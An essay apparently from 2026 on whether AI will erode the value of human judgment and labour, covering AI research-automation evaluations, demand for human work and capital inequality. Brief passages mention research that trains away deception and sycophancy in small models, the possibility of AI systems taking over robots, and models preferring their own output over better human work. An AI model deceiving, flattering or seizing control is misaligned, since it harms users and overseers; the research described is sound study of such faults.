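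When the success rate on single tasks doubles, the success rate on longer projects more than doubles. If a project needs three two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and success on each is independent, an agent would have finished it unaided about 1% of the time in March and 10% in October. But these figures mostly measure implementation skill, because researchers had already decided that the tasks were worth doing. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

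Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data to see whether AI was affecting the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up the company's research, though by how much is very uncertain. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

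This is moderately good evidence for step 2, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4. We also cannot tell from one increase in speed which column of the table we are in. Finally, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so models could be improving more slowly at judgment.

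### Choosing experiments

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose good problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Choosing problems requires opportunity judgment, while choosing experiments for a given problem is closer to payoff judgment.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgment about experiments separately from coding skill. It gave each AI model eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the same problems with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

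They scored each model by how much computing time it saved:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / AI's computing time to reach the same score

If an expert needs 20 hours and the AI needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. Since December 2025 the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

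The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's and ignoring computing time, doubled steadily about every 15 months. The time AI takes to match experts is therefore improving much faster than its ability to surpass them. This benefits an employer who needs an adequate answer quickly more than one who wants a better answer than anyone has found.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers on a similar problem. The agents looked for training methods to correct ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, testing each idea with about half an hour of training. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults.

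The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while people closed 20%. Wen and colleagues had already found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents could outperform people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

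Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the humans. People could not see their results and try again, while the AI's figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. That much luck would not explain the 65-point gap, but the lack of feedback might explain much of it.

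A second experiment is more informative about human judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The two sets performed about equally well, so starting from a human idea made no detectable difference. People still decided which faults to fix and how to measure success.

### When trying is cheaper than choosing

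The agents may have done without human advice because they could afford to try so many ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for its experiments, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Suppose someone with good judgment finds a method that works after 5 attempts, while someone with poor judgment needs 50. Good judgment saves 45 attempts:

| Cost of one attempt | Value of good judgment for each method found |
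|---|---|
| $10,000 | $450,000 |
| $100 | $4,500 |
| $2 | $90 |

AI can reduce the value of judgment by making attempts cheap, even if its own judgment never improves. People with good judgment could still earn more in total if lower costs led them to pursue many more projects. Judgment also keeps its value where each attempt remains slow or expensive. A drug trial can take years, and opening restaurants on many streets to find the right one is expensive.

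### Choosing questions

AI does less well when it must find the research question itself. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better questions. The standard is demanding, since a leading scholar's published questions are the best of many he must have considered. Still, the result suggests that AI can surpass experts at designing studies while remaining worse at finding questions worth studying.

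*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a larger test, in which six models read the research literature in four fields as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they rated the AI's ideas lower, above all on their chances of success. The ideas that matched no human paper were rated lowest, which is evidence against the possibility that the models had found opportunities people had overlooked. In the chair example, this would be an AI whose extra suggestions are mostly bad, which leaves more for a good designer to contribute.

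*IdeaTaste* found that AI was weak at turning a broad direction into a specific plan, whereas Hall and Myers found that it was already good at designing studies. The fields, models and standards of comparison differ, so the results may not conflict. Designing a study once someone has stated a precise question may also be easier than getting from a general topic to a promising approach.

Judging ideas is simpler than inventing them, but AI is not reliably good at that either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. To find pairs with a clear answer, they had experienced researchers score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements and then rescore the proposals. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were far apart.

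Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model's result may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

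Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs were part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the assigned question. A consistent bias like this may be easier for developers to correct than a general lack of judgment.

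Human judgment was not very consistent either. Before the discussions, and without the filters, researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. An employer who wanted to pay extra for good research judgment would find it hard to tell who had it.

Current models also show a persistent optimism bias when judging research proposals in *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and used the reviewers' ratings to test whether models could recognise unsound methods. An adviser that approves most ideas leaves the choice to the person it advises. The Kenyan business owners were in roughly this position when some of them followed bad advice.

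### Initiative and ordinary work

Research proposals are only a small part of what people do at work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). When one of its researchers tried earlier to automate his job, AI failed every task. By October 2026, the best models earned 65% of the available points on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

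In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

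Relying on a first attempt looks like a lack of initiative, since a good employee improves a draft before anyone complains about it. It could also be a failure of calibration, where the model wrongly rates its draft as excellent and so doesn't revise it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion about longer projects in August 2026. The findings are tentative because the sample was small and evaluators have many choices in how to judge open-ended research. The team was also known for its position in the debate about recursive improvement, though it recruited some collaborators who disagreed.

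Mollick (2026) reports more favourable evidence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked the model to create the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and left everything else to it. It made a video with a twist ending, and he considered the video close to expert work. He calls the model "almost" AGI, though it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. One successful video is only anecdotal evidence, but Epoch's test might have missed this kind of creativity.

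In all of these tests, someone asked the AI to do something. The AI's need to be asked may not protect the value of human initiative for long, because a company can instruct an agent to look for improvements every night. Whether this pays off depends on how good the agent's suggestions are. Suppose each suggestion costs $5 to produce and $50 of a manager's time to check, and a good one is worth $2,000. If one suggestion in 20 is good, the company spends $1,100 to gain $2,000. If only one in 50 is good, it spends $2,750 for the same gain and loses money. In that case, an employee who brings the manager one good idea is still valuable, partly because the manager doesn't have to check 49 bad ones to find it.

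### Whether judgment lags because it is hard to score

Developers often train AI by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that score well. This works best when a computer can calculate the score quickly. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people should hand such "number-go-up" tasks over to AI but still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

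The test results mostly fit this explanation. AI did best in the experiments of Jaffe and Sherburn and of Chen and colleagues, where each attempt received a numerical score within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems to be easy to verify. AI did worst in *TASTE*, where the only standard was expert opinion. However, Hall and Myers found that AI had become good at designing political science studies, which no computer can easily score. Some judgment evidently carries over from work that developers can score to other work.

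The gap is closing quickly for judgment about experiments with fast results. The evidence shows no clear trend for choosing questions, because almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored too close to chance to reveal one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so the gap could close before a test detects it.

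Developers may also find ways to score what they can't score now. For example, each year's new papers provide new answers for *IdeaTaste* and could in principle provide training data. But training on them would reward AI for predicting what researchers will do, and the most valuable opportunity may be one that all of them would miss. Profits would be a better score for business ideas, though they can take years and depend partly on luck.

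### Forecasts and Narayanan's reply

Lermen (2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system of many AI agents by 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimates a 60% chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of that year. Lermen also cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they disagreed about when it would happen.

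Such forecasts can depend heavily on assumptions about research judgment. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the pace of AI progress, the probability that better research judgment alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that skill at short, easily scored problems carries over to the most advanced research. The results on choosing questions cast doubt on that assumption.

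In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes recursive improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan draws on research into how earlier technologies spread. For example, useful electrical products reached homes and factories long after scientists discovered the principles of electricity.

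His reply and the forecasts can both be right, because the forecasts are about what AI can do in a laboratory and his reply is about its effect on jobs. The delays he describes should be shortest in AI research, since the companies that build the models can use them immediately. Steps 1 and 2 could therefore happen years before step 4 affected a hospital or a building firm. But a premium for judgment can shrink even if everyone keeps their job.

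Narayanan advises people to develop agency, taste and judgment instead of trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. He argues that if AI turns out to amplify human ability, people who neglected these skills will have wasted the best time in history to learn them. This is a good reason to learn them if it's plausible that AI will amplify human ability and also plausible that it will replace people. But savings will be worth more than skills if AI does replace people, so the uncertainty is also a reason to divide effort between building skills and saving money.

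### Capability and authority

People may keep making decisions even when AI would make better ones, because laws and owners can reserve that authority for people. Pachocki has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research, which its July models had plausibly crossed, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Such rules can slow steps 1 and 2 by keeping people involved in research that AI could do alone.

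Authority can guarantee someone an income without rewarding good judgment. Suppose the law requires a licensed person to approve each of an AI's decisions, and each mistake costs the employer $1,000. A careless approver signs everything, while a careful one examines each decision and sometimes overrules the AI:

| AI mistakes in 100 decisions | Mistakes the careful approver corrects | Good decisions she wrongly overrules | Her extra value to the employer |
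|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | –$2,000 |

The law keeps both approvers employed in every row, and both may be very well paid if licences are scarce. But as the AI improves, the careful approver loses her premium, and in the last row the employer would rather hire someone who signs without reading.

Owners have a different kind of authority because they can choose what their AI pursues. If one owner wants cathedrals designed and another wants casinos, their difference in goals affects what the economy produces, even if neither has better judgment than the AI. Step 4 is therefore too strong if it means that nothing about people will matter. But these owners would receive their income because they own the AI, and an employee with far more initiative would have no claim to that income.

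## Demand for work because a person does it

Even if AI outperformed everyone, customers might still pay for some work because a person does it. A patient may want a nurse's company, and an audience may want to watch someone play the piano. This demand could keep wages above zero, although recent experiments have produced conflicting results about how strong it is. Whether it rewards attention and initiative depends on what customers want from the person, because sometimes they only care that the person is human.

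### Why spending might move towards people

Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), predicts that as AI makes goods cheap, spending will move to what he calls the relational sector. This consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, such as nursing, teaching, hospitality, live performance and handmade furniture. He opens with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save money, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café.

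The argument relies on the income effect, the change in what people buy as they get richer. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income effects account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and relative price changes account for the rest.

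Suppose a family spends $50,000 a year on manufactured goods and $10,000 on services from people. If AI makes the goods 90% cheaper, the same goods cost $5,000, which frees $45,000. If the family spends a third of that on additional services, services rise from 17% to 42% of its budget. If every family does the same and no more people offer these services, the providers' pay rises by 150%. This assumes that families' incomes don't fall. A family whose wages AI had cut might buy less of everything.

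American spending roughly fits the prediction. The richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. However, a family that pays for a tutor may want good teaching rather than a human teacher. Until recently it could not buy one without the other, so we can't tell from these figures which it would choose.

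Imas's own experiments come closer to separating the two. In work with Kristof Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-generated print, the increase was 21%. AI therefore weakened the appeal of exclusivity, but these percentages don't measure how much more people would pay for human-made art than for AI-generated art.

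### How much of total income this demand could sustain

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but expects it to remain substantial. The economist Philip Trammell examines this claim in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and starts with a formula that favours it:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of services that only people can provide. Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, spending divides as follows:

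| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Share of spending on people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Workers end up with nearly all the income because one more machine-made good becomes almost worthless. Even a mild preference for human services could therefore raise the labour share.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. But people then invented cars and smartphones to spend it on. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American national income. Imas's model leaves out the invention of new goods, which AI could speed up.

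People's limited time can also reduce demand for human work. A concert takes up an evening, so people who could have a much better evening with AI entertainment might not attend even if the concert were free. Similarly, people might turn down a free meal cooked by a person if a machine's meal tastes better, since eating one leaves little appetite for the other.

These are good reasons to expect the labour share to fall, but they are less worrying for wages. If the economy grew a thousandfold while performers' share of income fell from 0.6% to 0.06%, their total pay would still rise a hundredfold. The time problem is more serious, because it could reduce demand for human services to nothing.

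### What customers want from a person

In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would survive if machines did every task better. Besides comparative advantage, he identifies preference limits, where customers would rather have a person do the work, and moral limits, where people believe a person ought to do it.

He gives several reasons for such preferences. People may find a painting more beautiful because someone painted it, or admire what an athlete achieves compared with other people. Chess is his main example of achievement. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people and computers played as teams. Computers later became so strong that a human partner may add nothing. Chess between people is still extremely popular, which shows that spectators care about more than the quality of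 the moves.

Empathy is another reason to want a person to do the work. Susskind separates understanding what someone feels, which machines already do well, from feeling it with them, which he thinks would require a conscious machine. Most people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) similarly thought that chatbots could imitate empathy but could not share a feeling or care.

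Susskind also explains how each limit could fail. Someone who prefers a human doctor may change her mind if an AI doctor is much more likely to cure her, and future audiences may come to prefer art made by AI. A moral objection to AI judges will last only if the people who hold it would keep human judges no matter how much fairer AI became. Where a rule requiring a human does last, people may earn money just for being human, as the licensed approver who signs everything would.

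### Skills that come from experience

In *The Skill Content of AI*, Michael Wong (2026) proposes a limit on AI that does not depend on customers' tastes. He argues that some skills, such as seeing from a patient's posture that "I'm fine" isn't true, come only from living through situations. AI learns from records, and Wong assumes that no record contains the experience itself. He therefore sets what he calls AI's first-personal skill at zero.

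The effect depends on whether knowledge can make up for the missing skill. It can when a caller only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, but Wong thinks it can't when a doctor has to tell a patient she has cancer. The table applies his formula to both kinds of task, using illustrative numbers and giving the two skills equal weight.

| | Knowledge | First-personal skill | Output if both skills are essential | Output if one can replace the other |
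|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI with no first-personal skill | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| AI with very little | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 27 |

People keep doing the tasks in the fourth column however cheap AI becomes. As AI takes over other work, more spending goes to these tasks, but a person can attend to only one interaction at a time. In Wong's main simulation, the inflation-adjusted price of first-personal skill rises to 4.5 times its original level. The price of knowledge falls by 6% and then rises to 3.3 times its original level, because the remaining human tasks require knowledge too. These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. If a quarter of tasks required a person, instead of half, the price of first-personal skill would rise about fifteenfold. If the tasks left to people depended mostly on knowledge, the price of knowledge would rise more.

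The human domain is permanent only if that zero is exact. In the last row, AI has a fortieth of the person's first-personal skill and produces a twentieth as much. Wong gives each task to whoever produces more per dollar, so AI would get this one too once it cost less than a twentieth as much as a person. Restrepo's model assumes that enough computing power can make up for the human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a vastly better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked that touch. If they would accept it, his cap on wages applies to human doctors too.

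Wong's figure of zero looks doubtful for written comfort. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that readers rated AI's replies to personal stories as more compassionate than people's, even when the people were trained crisis responders. Readers who knew which replies came from AI still preferred them. But short written replies are an easy case for AI, and they don't test how well it reads posture or how much people value company.

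### Whether people still choose a person

Most people say they value human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. However, they did not have to pay anything to say so, and an experiment with real payments found no such premium.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Another AI gave the same agent a single instruction for each game, with no chance to test or improve the result. Other participants then bid to play the games. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for a game designed by AI and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Professionals in creative industries did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

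Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them. Buyers who saw no labels could not tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones. Amateur designers expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents, until they read its ideas.

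This is strong evidence against a general premium for human involvement, but these games had little of it. AI wrote the code for all of them, and players spent about a minute playing and never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to markets dominated by stars, such as music, and think familiarity between makers and buyers might matter.

The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer emotional support from a person or from AI. In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose sympathy from a person more often, but rated the replies higher when they chose AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference when participants were offered a live conversation. Between 63% and 76% chose AI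 over a human stranger, largely because they expected it to judge them less. When the researchers then assigned partners at random, only people who had originally chosen AI rated it above a human partner.

Preferences also changed quickly. After five minutes with AI, 70% of participants said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Daily conversations over 28 days moved people towards AI too, but only when the conversations became personal. This supports Susskind's warning that tastes can change. The comparison was with a stranger, though, and AI might do less well against a friend or a therapist of many years.

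Even a lasting preference for human work might not benefit the people who do it if buyers can't tell which work is human. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by AI. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. The pattern was similar when the favourite was made by AI. Many buyers might therefore pay extra for AI work in the belief that a person made it, unless someone certified its origin.

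Live events largely avoid this problem because the audience can see the performer. A record 159 million people attended shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026). This figure shows that live music is popular, but it is weak evidence of how concerts would fare against much better AI entertainment.

### Presence, care and performance

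If customers only want a person to be present, nearly anyone can do the job. Suppose hospitals hire people to sit with patients who are waiting for test results. Demand might be so high that sitters earn $100 an hour, but a sitter with unusual initiative would earn no more than the others. The high wage would be a scarcity rent that all of them receive for being human.

Attention can also earn carers more. A carer who stays alert through a long shift may notice that a client has stopped eating, and one with initiative may find out why without being asked. Families would pay more for her if they could tell that she was better. But AI could erode part of this premium, because a monitoring system could detect the uneaten meals and alert any carer. Her own attention would then earn extra only if the client valued it for its own sake, for example because he likes being remembered by someone he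 knows. Imas says customers of such services pay for attention and memory as well as warmth.

Even then, her premium is limited because she can care for only a few people. A performer can reach thousands at once, so a much smaller preference can produce a much larger pay gap:

| | Customers at a time | Extra each would pay per hour for the better person | Difference in hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
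| Carer | 1 | $10 | $10 |
| Pianist | 20,000 | $1 | $20,000 |

Performers benefit from years of self-directed practice, and a tournament chess player also needs the endurance to concentrate for hours. Differences in practice and endurance still matter when AI plays better, because the audience is comparing people with one another. But few people can earn a living this way. If the best pianist fills the hall, someone who practises almost as well may have no audience. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers alone could keep the labour share significant, while everyone else's wages became a negligible part of national income.

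Handmade goods fall between care and performance. A potter can make only so many bowls, which limits her income but makes each bowl more exclusive. Imas says "You don't need to be Picasso" to do such work, since a customer may want something that a particular person made for them. Initiative might help the potter find customers and decide what to offer them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's market showed no sign of an exceptional group of human designers whose games beat the AI's best. Better ideas alone may therefore not earn a premium where buyers have no connection to the maker.

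That connection may depend on traits other than attention and initiative. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, considers whether people would be ranked by likability if Imas is right, and points out that there need not be a single ranking because different customers may like different people. This would spread the income more widely. Still, a shy, very attentive carer could earn less than a charming but less attentive one.

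## Arguments about rank and ownership once wages matter less

Likable carers and exceptional pianists could keep earning more than others in a very rich automated economy. But if nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, as in Restrepo's model, differences in pay may hardly affect who is rich. Writers on AI disagree about what would determine people's rank instead, and about whether someone who starts near the bottom could still rise through initiative.

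### The "permanent underclass"

In the 1980s, Americans used the word "underclass" for poor people who lived on welfare although they could work, often amid crime and drug abuse. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (May 2026) contrasts this with the word's current meaning in Silicon Valley. It quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who describes a belief in the AI industry that people have only a short time to build wealth before machines can replace all labour, after which everyone would stay in the class they were in. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect this.

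Saxifrage's *Escape the Permanent Underclass* describes a related fear of being unable to afford the best AI. Someone who doesn't make full use of $200-a-month subscriptions today might never earn enough for a $20,000 plan later.

These fears combine several arguments with different premises:

| What matters most | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | AI can do any job, capital earns far more than work, and nobody redistributes much | People who are rich when AI takes over stay on top |
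| Agency | Good AI is cheap, but someone must still decide what to do with it | People who direct AI well rise |
| Access | AI agents compete for their users, and better or more numerous agents cost more | People with the most and best agents win |
| Positional goods | Some goods cannot multiply, and people care how they compare with others | Competition for rank continues however rich everyone is |

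### Why wealth might persist

Money does not reliably buy outstanding work today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. A rich person has to recognise talent, compete for the few people who have it and persuade them to work on someone else's project. AI that could do any job would remove these obstacles, because its owner could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as she could pay for. Talented people without money would then have little to offer that the rich could not get from AI.

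In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why wealth inequality might also keep growing. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to rise because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when production needed both labour and capital. As owners accumulated hammers, each extra hammer was worth less and each worker's labour was worth more, so wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers would end this check on inequality. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) similarly argue that automation benefits owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers.

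Ownership is already much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies, which they expect to gain far more from automation than ordinary houses. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares and the poorer half own 1%. If all income came from capital, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. That would exceed the highest income Gini on record for any country, which is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

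In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, written with Nils Gilman, Milanović (2026) reports that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for both labour income and capital income, a share that has risen since the early 1980s. Some presumably bought their assets out of high pay, while others inherited them. If AI made high pay rare, fewer people could become owners by working.

The ownership argument also holds only if owners keep control of what they own. Zvi notes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume a world that continues to support humanity. If a government or the AI systems took over the robots, shares in them might be worthless.

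### How much better the choices would have to be

Suppose Maya and Leo are equally talented, but Maya has $100,000 of capital and Leo has $1 million. Each earns $20,000 a year in wages and spends all of it. Their capital earns 20% a year, which they reinvest. In the first year, that return is $20,000 for Maya and $200,000 for Leo. After 20 years, Maya has about $3.8 million and Leo has about $38 million.

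Maya could catch up by investing better or by saving more from her pay. To do it by investing, she needs a return *r* for which

(1 + *r*)^years = 10 × 1.2^years

| Years to catch up | Return Maya needs while Leo earns 20% | Or what she must save from her pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | $215,000 |
| 20 | 35% | $185,000 |
| 30 | 30% | $181,000 |
| 50 | 26% | $180,000 |

The last column never falls below $180,000, because Leo's extra $900,000 earns that much in a year. Even if initiative doubled Maya's wage and she saved the whole increase, she would have only about a fifth of Leo's wealth after 20 years, instead of a tenth. A 100% wage premium would be enormous compared with what labour economists have measured for any trait.

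Some people invest persistently better than others. Using 12 years of Norwegian tax records, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues found large differences in returns, even among people who held similar kinds of assets (*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, 2020). A lasting personal component accounted for 60% of the variation they could explain. In an earlier version of the study, people at the 90th percentile earned 5 percentage points more in a given year than people at the 10th. If Maya beat Leo by that much every year, she would need 56 years to catch up. She is also less likely than Leo to be the better investor, because returns tend to rise with wealth.

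If AI manages both portfolios equally well, better judgment can't help Maya, and Leo stays ten times richer. Trammell and Patel expect individual investing genius to stop mattering eventually, although richer people may be able to buy better advice. Suppose the best AI adviser raises returns from 20% to 25% and costs $10,000 a year. Leo gains $40,000 in the first year after paying the fee. Maya would gain only $5,000 before paying it, so she waits four years, until she has enough capital for the adviser to be worth hiring. By then Leo is about 11.5 times as rich as she is. That ratio keeps rising towards 14, because the fee takes a larger share of her capital than of his.

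Maya could still catch up in about 26 years if Leo spent half of what his capital earns while she reinvested everything hers earns. Patience would then matter more than judgment, although people can save everything their capital earns only if they have something else to live on. She could also take a fair bet with a one in ten chance of multiplying her money by ten, which would otherwise leave her with nothing. Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up to take unusual risks, but warn them that they will probably lose everything.

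### Rising by directing AI

swyx, in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, is more optimistic. The writer, whose name is Shawn Wang, accepts that gaps will widen. He mentions AI researchers at Meta who earn $500,000 a year while others in its superintelligence laboratory earn more than $25 million. But he argues that people can now learn English or programming faster than ever, and can start companies more easily and make them grow faster. AI will therefore sort people mainly by agency rather than IQ, and those who use it with enough initiative will probably escape the underclass.

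These opportunities are valuable while new companies need human founders, because a founder with little money can end up with shares worth millions. Few other routes let people multiply their capital by ten quickly. Trammell and Patel call this "wealth churn" and expect it to end once AI can do the founder's job. An investor could then fund a hundred start-ups run by AI and keep all the shares. If swyx is right about the next few years and Trammell and Patel are right about what follows, initiative will pay well for a while and then stop paying. People who had used it to acquire shares would stay rich, but the children of people without shares could not get rich the same way.

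Each founder's gain would also shrink if many people did the same, as with the initiative training in Togo. A thousand similar companies would lower prices for customers but would not move a thousand people up the ranking.

### More agents and better agents

Even someone with great initiative needs AI agents to carry out her plans. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between having an agent, having a good one and having many. These advantages can compound, since a large team of excellent agents can attempt things that one mediocre agent cannot. Users also differ in machine fluency, so equal access would not guarantee equal results.

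The value of having more agents depends on what people use them for. Suppose Leo can afford 100 agents and Maya can afford 10. If both need help with a tax form, one agent each is enough. If both are searching for the same patentable drug, and the chance of finding it first is proportional to the number of agents, Leo has a 91% chance and Maya has 9%. If she gets twice as much out of each agent as he does, her chance rises to 17%. She would need to get ten times as much out of each agent to match his chance.

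Unequal access therefore does most harm in contests. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a company's more capable agent consistently beat a customer's weaker one. They also discuss "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI assistance for every citizen. It could help poor people claim benefits or challenge an unfair bill, but it would not make Maya's search team as large as Leo's. A cap on the strongest agents would narrow that gap, but it could slow innovation.

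As long as anyone with enough money can buy the best agents, access to them depends mostly on what people own. Sharp and colleagues' argument adds a point separate from ownership when a company or a government decides who may use the agents.

### Goods that cannot multiply

AI could make someone far richer than people are today and still leave them unable to afford some positional goods, whose value depends on others having less of them. Suppose people will spend up to 30% of their income on rent, and only one flat in a building has a sea view. Nora earns $80,000 a year and Sam earns $50,000, so Nora can outbid him by paying a little over $15,000 a year. If both incomes rise a hundredfold, Nora still gets the flat, but she pays a little over $1.5 million.

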